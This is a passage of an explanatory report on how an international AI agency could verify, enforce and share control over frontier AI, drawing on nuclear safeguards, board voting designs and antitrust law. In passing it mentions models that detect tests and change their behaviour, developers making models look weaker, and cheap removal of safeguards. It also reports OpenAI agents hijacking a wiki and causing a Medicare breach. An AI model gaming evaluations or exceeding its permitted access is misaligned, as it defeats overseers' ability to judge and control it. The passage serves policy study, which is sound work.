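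Her hardware list, by contrast, scores low for a political reason. A data centre can count its own chips without new science, but nobody has the authority to make it report the number to an international body. Tools that measure radioactivity have a different problem, because AI models and chips emit none that would distinguish a dangerous project from a harmless one.

These scores measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database would have helped little with the Medicare breach, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records until September 2026. It might be more useful for finding a large data centre that a government had not declared. Krawec therefore recommends combining open sources and voluntary disclosures with third-party checks such as inspections.

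### Separating the inspector from the penalty

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, divides the work among four institutions. The first is national regulation of frontier AI. An International AI Agency, distinct from Chesterman's IAIA, would harmonise the national rules, check compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to countries that failed its checks. Finally, the United States, its allies and several companies would jointly train frontier models.

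The chip agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. The agency would establish the facts and governments that control the chip supply would impose the penalty, without needing the Security Council.

Belfield's agency would grow in stages. National institutes would test new models and agree on methods, and AI summits would turn the results into common safeguards. The agency would first check whether companies had published what they promised, and only much later inspect data centres. Inspectors might then check a random sample of chips for tampering with their monitoring features. The agency would look at individual companies and sites, unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose.

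The chip agreement could begin with a register of who owns each advanced chip. Belfield thinks reports from just six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, an inspector could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would take slightly longer if someone had moved the chip to another continent.

Belfield expects the agency would probably consist of US allies, without China, because of mutual suspicion and Chinese objections to American chip controls. He thinks the chip agreement would be better for China than a complete ban, because it offers a way to regain access, but China might see it as a demand to open its data centres to its rivals' inspectors. An agency without China could not verify what Chinese developers were doing, so its American members would have less reason to accept limits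 on their own companies.

### What inspectors could measure

Inspectors can use an instrument to measure the percentage of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5%, while weapons generally need around 90%. The measurement does not depend on who owns the uranium or how long the inspector spends on it.

An AI model might pass or fail the same test depending on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, the tester allows it to use. The UK AI Security Institute ran a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model it tested could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models can also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model and its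 training records does not solve this problem.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommends that developers compare their models by a simpler measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and developers could agree not to go below a certain level until they understood their models well enough.

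Perplexity doesn't capture gains from the second stage of training, in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. A developer could also cheat by making a model look weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity would be poor because it would predict ordinary text badly.

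Supporters of inspection reply that an agency can count chips and data centres instead. Belfield accepts that a finished model is only software, but notes that training one takes enormous amounts of hardware and electricity. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material works well for chips. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships out 5,000 and ends with 114,400, then 600 are missing. Chips can be counted exactly, so inspectors don't have to allow for a 1% measurement error. The method does not work for models, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

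Missing chips are also hard to find because, as Hatz points out in her review of the nuclear analogy, they are not radioactive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips.

### When better algorithms replace chips

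Counting chips is less informative if developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer of them. Belfield warned that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

That has now happened. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. By Belfield's figures, 10²⁶ operations is only five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

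In many laws and proposals, extra duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone would miss some capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union already presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

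A lower threshold catches more models but makes them harder to find. The number of chips a developer needs is:

chips = operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. For a training run of 90 days, the formula gives these results:

| Operations in training | H100 chips needed |
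|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 |

An inspector could hardly miss a building with 32,000 chips, but 3,200 would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. A developer with 1,000 chips, the number at which Trager and colleagues might require a licence, could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days. The smuggled chips could have completed the same number in eight weeks if someone had connected them all in one place.

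The threshold would also have to change as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Trager and colleagues foresaw this in 2023 and wanted the threshold adjusted over time, but a treaty that required all members to ratify each change would be too slow. The statute could instead let the agency's technical staff propose a new figure every six months. The figure would take effect unless a majority of members objected.

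A pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN's Shortform (2026), called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered "most" Claude models, so the strongest might have used more computing power.

There are also better reasons to keep counting chips. Researchers need them to discover improved algorithms in the first place, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

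software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In this model, a developer that lost half its research computing power but kept the same labour would progress at about 73% of its former speed. The exponents are uncertain, but they suggest that limits on chips would slow software progress without stopping it.

Some new algorithms also work best for developers with large computers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method improves efficiency by only 10% in a tiny training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A small developer who copied the method would gain much less than a large one. The number of chips someone has also limits how many copies of a finished model they can run, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of agents working at once.

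An agency would learn more from a country's total stock of advanced chips, and what they are used for, than from the size of a single training run. The stock sets a rough limit on what a developer could build or run. Tracking it would be a large job, because Epoch AI estimates that leading frontier developers probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power, and its *Data Insights* reports that new capacity doubles every nine months.

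Counting chips would not reveal whether a particular model is dangerous. Gomes cites research that found someone could remove a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. Only tests of the model itself could detect such a change, so inspectors would need access to models as well as buildings.

### Detecting a breach and stopping it

An agency can discover a lot without being able to change the outcome, as happened in Iran. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not disclosed to the IAEA. Inspectors investigated, and in 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after the sites were revealed.

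*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses that the IAEA could inspect Iran and report it but had to leave punishment to governments. The IAEA's Statute lets its Board cut off the Agency's help and its members suspend a country's privileges, but neither penalty would deter a government that wanted a bomb. The OPCW has had the same problem with Syria, which Russia protected in the Security Council.

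Sanctions eventually helped bring about a deal that took effect in 2016. Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal two years later and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran then gradually exceeded those limits.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. The attacks were meant to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but they made what was left of it harder to monitor. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

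Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings, yet Iran was still bombed. He supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, but does not expect good inspections to settle a conflict between governments.

He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the American and Israeli governments disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, an agency for AI might track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it slowed down research.

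Governments could also have much less time to respond with AI than with nuclear weapons. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to act. Brundage thinks a critical change in an AI system might take months, hours or even seconds. A ban on chip exports would have little effect that quickly, since a developer could keep using the chips it already had.

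Belfield mentions a faster method, in which each chip would need regular electronic permission to keep working at full speed. An agency that controlled the permissions could slow down a data centre from abroad. But few governments would run their hospitals or banks on chips that a foreign body could disable, and hackers who stole the agency's keys could do a lot of damage.

National governments can act quickly without such a device. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to take two models offline within hours. An agency's statute could require every member to have the legal power to halt a dangerous project in its territory. It could also require a member that chose not to use that power after an adverse finding to explain why to the other members in writing.

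## How states, companies, researchers and civil society could share control

The founders would also have to decide who controls the agency's powers. Marcus and Reuel wanted "guidance and buy-in" from many groups but did not explain who could outvote whom. A group can take part in an international body in at least four ways:

- Being heard: it may speak or send a paper, and nobody has to answer.
- Being consulted: the agency must ask for its views before deciding, and usually has to respond to them.
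- Holding a seat: its representative attends the meeting, sees the papers and can argue, but does not count in the result.
- Holding a vote: its representative counts.

Board members can influence decisions even without a vote. Many boards try to reach consensus before they vote, so a well-briefed non-voting member may do more to shape a text than a poorly briefed voting member. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, companies and civil society can give their views, but only governments will negotiate the "common understandings" planned for 2027.

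### Five working arrangements

| Body | Who votes | Share of votes held by the regulated or supplying industry |
|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | Two government delegates, one employer and one worker per country | 25% |
| Gavi | 27 board members: 10 from governments, 9 independent individuals, 4 from large funders and agencies, 2 from vaccine makers, 1 from research institutes, 1 from civil society | 7% |
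| World Anti-Doping Agency | Governments and the sports movement, in equal numbers | About 50% |
| International Union for Conservation of Nature | Two houses, one for states and government agencies, one for non-governmental and indigenous peoples' organisations | None |
| International Telecommunication Union | 194 member states; more than 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies belong without a vote on treaties | None on treaties |

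The International Labour Organization has used its formula since its founding in 1919, as the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Chapter I.—Organisation* shows. Delegates vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can oppose its government. A labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If all delegates voted, governments would have half the votes and would need the support of a third of the employer and worker delegates to pass a convention. Employer delegates could block it with the support of just over a sixth of the government delegates.

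States accept votes for employers and workers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) because a convention binds only the countries that later ratify it. They would be more cautious about sharing votes in an AI agency whose decisions took effect at once. Employers at the ILO also face trade unions with members, money and lawyers, while people who use chatbots have no comparable organisations to represent them.

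Even so, a minority can block the ILO's work without winning a vote. In 2012 the employers disputed whether one of its conventions protects the right to strike. The committee that reviews violations needs employers and workers to agree, so it examined no country's case that year.

Vaccine makers are represented on Gavi's board, and Gavi buys vaccines from some of them. Aid charities have criticised this, but the vaccine makers hold only two votes, and board members must stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest.

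The sports movement supplies half the core budget of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and about half its board. It shares control equally with governments because sports federations can ban athletes, while governments can search luggage and prosecute dealers. AI developers and governments depend on each other in a similar way. Shared control can divide loyalties, however. WADA's president during the Russian doping scandal, Craig Reedie, was also a vice-president of the International Olympic Committee until 2016. WADA still urged the Committee to consider excluding Russia's whole team from that year's Games, but the Committee declined to exclude it.

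A motion at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) needs a majority in each of two houses, one for states and government agencies and one for non-governmental members. In 2021 IUCN's members called for a moratorium on deep-sea mining, by 81 votes to 18 in the governmental house and 577 to 32 in the other. If IUCN had counted all these votes together, the non-governmental side would have outnumbered the governments by about six to one. States tolerate this power-sharing partly because IUCN's resolutions do not bind them.

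The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives companies a larger role in technical work than in politics. Companies help draft its standards and can take part in approving those without regulatory consequences, but only states vote on treaties. Companies can still influence treaties in other ways: when the ITU revised its telecommunications treaty in 2012, the American delegation included employees of large telecoms and internet companies.

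### A board of 24

Suppose an AI agency has a board of 12 states, 4 companies, 4 research institutes and 4 civil society groups, and that everyone attends and votes yes or no. Its statute might require two-thirds of all votes. Alternatively, it might divide the board into two houses, as IUCN does, and require 7 of the 12 states and 7 of the 12 other members. In either case:

votes needed to block = members − votes needed to pass + 1

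That gives 24 − 16 + 1 = 9 for the whole board, and 12 − 7 + 1 = 6 for each house.

| | Two-thirds of all 24 | 7 of 12 states and 7 of 12 others |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to pass | 16 | 14, seven in each house |
| Votes needed to block | 9 | 6 in the same house |
| The 12 states alone | Can block but not pass | Can block but not pass |
| Allies the 4 companies need to block | 5 of any kind | 2 research institutes or civil society groups |
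| The 12 other members plus 4 states | Can pass | Cannot pass |

The two-house rule protects governments, because the other members cannot pass a decision that most states oppose. But it also makes the companies much stronger. They hold a sixth of the votes on the whole board but a third of those in their own house, so they need only two allies for a majority there, compared with five on the whole board.

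Compared with the two-thirds rule, the two-house rule helps the companies most against measures that nearly every other member supports. Suppose the four companies oppose a measure and each of the other 20 members has a 10% chance of joining them, independently of the rest. The chance that the measure fails is about 4% under the two-thirds rule and 19% with two houses. If each member has a 25% chance of joining them, the figures are 59% and 65%.

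Real members would not decide independently. Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often happens through money and careers. Two research institutes that rely on a company's free computing power might be enough to block a decision under the two-house rule. The statute could require every non-state member to publish its funding, and limit the research and civil society seats to members who receive no more than, say, 10% of their income from AI companies.

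The founders could also give the companies seats without votes. The second house would then have eight voting members and a decision would need five votes, so the companies would have to persuade four members to block it. Under the two-thirds rule, a decision would need 14 of the remaining 20 votes, so the companies would have to persuade seven members to block it.

Choosing carefully what the board votes on is an even more effective protection. If a safety warning goes out unless the board votes against it, the companies have to win a vote to stop it instead of blocking a vote to issue it. If they had votes of their own, they would need 12 allies under the two-thirds rule, or ten under the two-house rule (three from their own house and seven states). This works for publishing test results, but a new limit on AI models would still need the board's approval.

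Companies would not always vote together, and one may want a strict rule because it hurts a rival. In 1971 an executive of a firm that made boiler safety devices was vice-chairman of a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit that writes safety codes. The executive helped arrange a letter in the society's name suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and the firm's salespeople used the letter to win customers. The US Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. An AI company that helped write safety tests could similarly favour tests that its own models pass easily.

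The 12 states are not immune to capture either. Harris and Deb describe how Mistral AI, a French developer co-founded by a former French digital minister, fought the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. The company had no vote, but France, Germany and Italy then argued for much of what it wanted when they pressed for self-regulation of such models in the final negotiations.

### What companies would bring, and what they would risk

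The best reason to include AI companies is that they have the models, records of how they behave and many of the people who understand them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through its own search. Anthropic's disclosure in December showed that many capable models fall below the computing threshold in several laws. A board that set such a threshold without asking developers could easily choose the wrong number.

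This is a good reason to consult companies, or to require them to hand over information, but not to give them a vote. Supporters of a vote need a further argument, such as that companies obey rules more willingly when they help to make them. That is plausible for shared testing formats, which save every developer work, but less so for a limit that would cost one of them billions of dollars.

The main objection to giving companies votes is that they would be judging themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warns that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks worse. He proposes, among other measures, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together.

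In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees about the race but objects to putting Amodei in charge of the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and tells investors its potential market is worth $30 trillion. A slowdown might cost Anthropic sales, but it could also help the company keep its lead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes beyond self-regulation and calls for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Amodei also argues that a leading company can get its competitors to adopt better practices, since they copy whatever attracts good recruits. That may be true of practices that help with hiring, but few recruits would choose an employer because of the rules it accepted about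 when to stop training a model.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary restraint. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms President Trump offered technology leaders on 29 September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An agency run on those terms would add little to what companies already do.

Chesterman and Hall want companies to be "part of the conversation, but not owners of it". They see a role for voluntary commitments but do not think these can replace public authority. Their position would allow companies a seat like those at the ITU, but hardly an equal split like WADA's. The ITU's distinction would suit AI well, because companies could help decide how to run a test while public representatives decided what result should trigger a warning or a restriction.

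Companies would still have influence without a vote. Harris and Deb recall that Sam Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI's products from Europe if the EU made developers disclose their use of copyrighted training material. Thierry Breton, a European commissioner, challenged the threat, and Altman backed down. A country with a much smaller market might have given in.

### Who speaks for everyone else

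Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that governments, technology companies, academia and civil society attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. The meeting lasted two days, which is a short time for so many speakers. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, their speeches would have taken more than eight hours, not counting any by companies or charities.

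The Dialogue reached countries that earlier meetings had missed. António Guterres said in November that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the delegations. He almost certainly did not mean "any discussion" literally, because the General Assembly had already debated and adopted resolutions on AI. But the figure is close to that of the UN's advisory body, which found in 2024 that 118 countries had been left out.

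Small countries gain little control from being consulted once. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at a summit there on 23 November that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted this "kill switch" to be a condition of sale. The idea is attractive because a country could use the switch without winning a vote at an agency, but Barbados alone has little bargaining power. An agency could write a standard contract clause for many small countries to demand together.

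If the United States and China had permanent seats on the 24-member board, the other 191 UN members would share ten seats, or about 19 countries per seat. Sharing a seat can work if the countries take turns and the current holder reports back to the others, but small governments also need experts to read the board's papers. The ILO lets each delegate bring two advisers for every agenda item. An AI agency could pay for advisers for its poorer members, which would cost far less than giving each country its own AI institute.

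Countries without AI industries can also contribute by supplying testers. In a brief released the day before the Barbados summit, the UN's scientific panel warned that AI models still work far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages. Speakers of those languages are the best people to test for such failures. Governments that supplied some of the testers would have a stronger claim to a vote on test priorities, although the right to vote shouldn't depend on it.

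Civil society groups and these governments cannot stand in for each other. Their priorities differed in the consultations before the Global Dialogue. A government that uses facial recognition to track its critics also represents those critics poorly, and an independent group may be the only one willing to raise the issue.

Deciding which groups should hold the seats is harder. The ILO requires governments to choose employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, where these exist. The conference can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote, which partly protects it from a government that sends a fake trade unionist. No comparable organisation represents society at large on AI.

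In 2000, ICANN, the internet domain-name body, let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. About 34,000 of the hundreds of millions of people online voted, and ICANN soon abandoned the experiment. An open election for an AI agency might do better today, but a company or government with many supporters could distort it, as could many AI agents posing as people.

Choosing established groups would be simpler but less representative. Harris and Deb name seven organisations working on AI governance, including Amnesty International, Access Now and the Future of Life Institute. Most are headquartered in North America or Britain, and one is the centre that Marcus and Reuel helped to launch. Funding is another complication. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and now runs one of the leading AI companies, though the institute has since given that company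 poor marks for safety. As a workable compromise, accredited groups could elect the four representatives and be required to publish all their funding, with at least two of the seats reserved for groups based in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

### When competitors agree on safety

Companies that agree among themselves on safety limits may break antitrust law. The law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer, because customers lose the benefits of competition. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by whether they help or harm competition, a test known as the rule of reason.

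*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) is an Associated Press report on a case that chatbot subscribers filed in California on 18 September. Amodei had published his first essay on pacing six days earlier, and Altman, Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it the same day. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the United States. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

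The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to each company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking the government for regulation. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure is the companies' best reason for wanting to act together, but it also supports the claim that competition would have produced faster progress.

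The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising one another anything, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. But antitrust law allows successful plaintiffs to claim three times their losses, so even a weak case can discourage companies from talking to one another.

Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay, asking the US government to mediate safety talks between laboratories, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. They could both be right, because the antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. A joint promise to delay stronger models is much riskier than telling a competitor about a security flaw, which rarely reduces competition. The US antitrust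 authorities said in 2014 that they did not see their laws as an obstacle to properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information.

Good intentions would not necessarily make such a promise legal. American engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the ban, ruling that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case to argue that agencies should not trade off competition against safety.

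Most of the experts the Chamber asked opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Several other lawyers see room for cooperation:

- Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.
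- Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security risks.
- Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that American state governments can authorise safety cooperation without breaching federal antitrust law.

The companies have found little political support for a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or building barriers against rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao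 (2026), writing from a different political direction, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Their suspicion has some basis in other industries. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had used meetings on technical development to agree with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could likewise use a safety forum to agree to keep safety to a minimum. The case also shows that an American waiver would not be enough, since other governments have their own competition laws.

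### Whether a public agency would help

A public agency could remove much of the antitrust risk by setting the limit itself. Each company would give the agency its evidence separately, and governments would make the agency's limit law. Companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with their competitors. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask a government to regulate them.

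An agency that only published recommendations, however, would offer companies little protection from lawsuits if they promised one another to follow its limits on the pace of AI. Even a binding international limit might not protect them until Congress wrote it into American law.

If companies had votes, they could use them to restrict competition. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told people without a dental licence to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because its members competed in the market they regulated and the state did not actively supervise them.

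Four companies on a board of 24 would not control it as the dentists controlled theirs. Still, if all four voted for a limit that delayed a fifth company's model, the fifth company's lawyers would have a public record of competitors acting together. AI companies may therefore prefer to speak at meetings without voting.

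## Where governments and companies stand, and how an agency could begin

Governments would have to create any agency that can make binding rules. In the last months of 2026, many of them declared their support for international cooperation on AI, but most of their statements back talks and common standards, and only a few mention an agency. Talks require a government only to attend. Common standards, such as a shared method for testing models, require more but leave each government's own regulators in charge. An agency would have staff and powers that no single member controls.

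### The September call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal with leaders from other countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
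2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders' wording about the institution is cautious. Governments can explore an idea for years without adopting it, and a body that enables verification might only publish methods for others to use. The leaders also want UN members to build on existing mechanisms, so expanding a current body might satisfy them. Even so, they went further than the UN's advisory body, which in 2024 chose not to recommend an agency.

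The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed the appeal at publication. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The appeal remained open to other leaders.

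None of the 20 countries is home to a leading frontier developer, so their leaders were mostly asking for oversight of other countries' companies, which made the appeal easy to sign. But the lack of oversight had already harmed some of these countries. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and the appeal came out two days after Anthony Albanese's office learned of the Medicare breach.

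The list includes five of the ten members of the network of national AI institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. Kenya has also joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so a government can evidently support all three efforts at once.

### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AI. In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Stanciuc (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

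The United States was the clearest opponent of an agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, saw no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). So the US government accepts some talks but is wary of where they might lead, which makes it harder for supporters of an agency to present talks as a harmless first step.

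This was settled policy. Three months earlier, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had told a summit in Washington that governments should see AI "through the lens of opportunity". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged countries to form partnerships among free-market economies rather than build a global framework.

Gold (2026) writes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies are isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. They are less isolated on the narrower question of an agency. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that any dialogue should be among governments and based on consensus.

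China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua, he called for countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards, and hoped they would soon reach broad consensus on a global framework. He also objected to countries forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that on 24 November he again told the Council that the UN should take the lead, and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers.

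The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, which is a much weaker position than asking for inspectors. If the framework needs broad consensus, any large country, including China, can delay it. Fu's complaint about barriers would also apply to an agency like Belfield's, whose members would punish a breach by restricting chip exports.

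France and Britain were more positive but vague about institutions. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the early atomic age and urged states to build a global mechanism within the UN to govern AI. That term could mean an agency or an annual meeting. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

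Borenstein and Peltz describe the heads of the AI companies as pleading with the UN to regulate their technology. The requests reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) are more modest. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure models' capabilities and risks, faster incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new vulnerabilities. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him saying that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

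Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). He also asked for common safety tests, notification of incidents that matter to global security, and systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Rival states would need someone they all trust to run those systems, and this need is the best argument for an agency in the executives' proposals.

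A bioweapons ban would not need a new body. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A committee with a few experts reviews what states have done. The Council could add duties concerning AI models in one resolution if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

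Two other speakers asked for more than Altman did. Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and licences for frontier AI. He told the Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and argued that the companies could slow down if they chose. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share the full records of what their agents do. His company had been the victim of OpenAI's agents in July and had needed such records. He also urged countries to use open-source models more, and he had a commercial interest in this because Hugging Face hosts them.

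### A hotline, a pledge and a deadline

Two days after the Council met, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They had agreed on it at a summit in Washington, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits whose next round was due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, but some experts thought such channels could stop problems from escalating.

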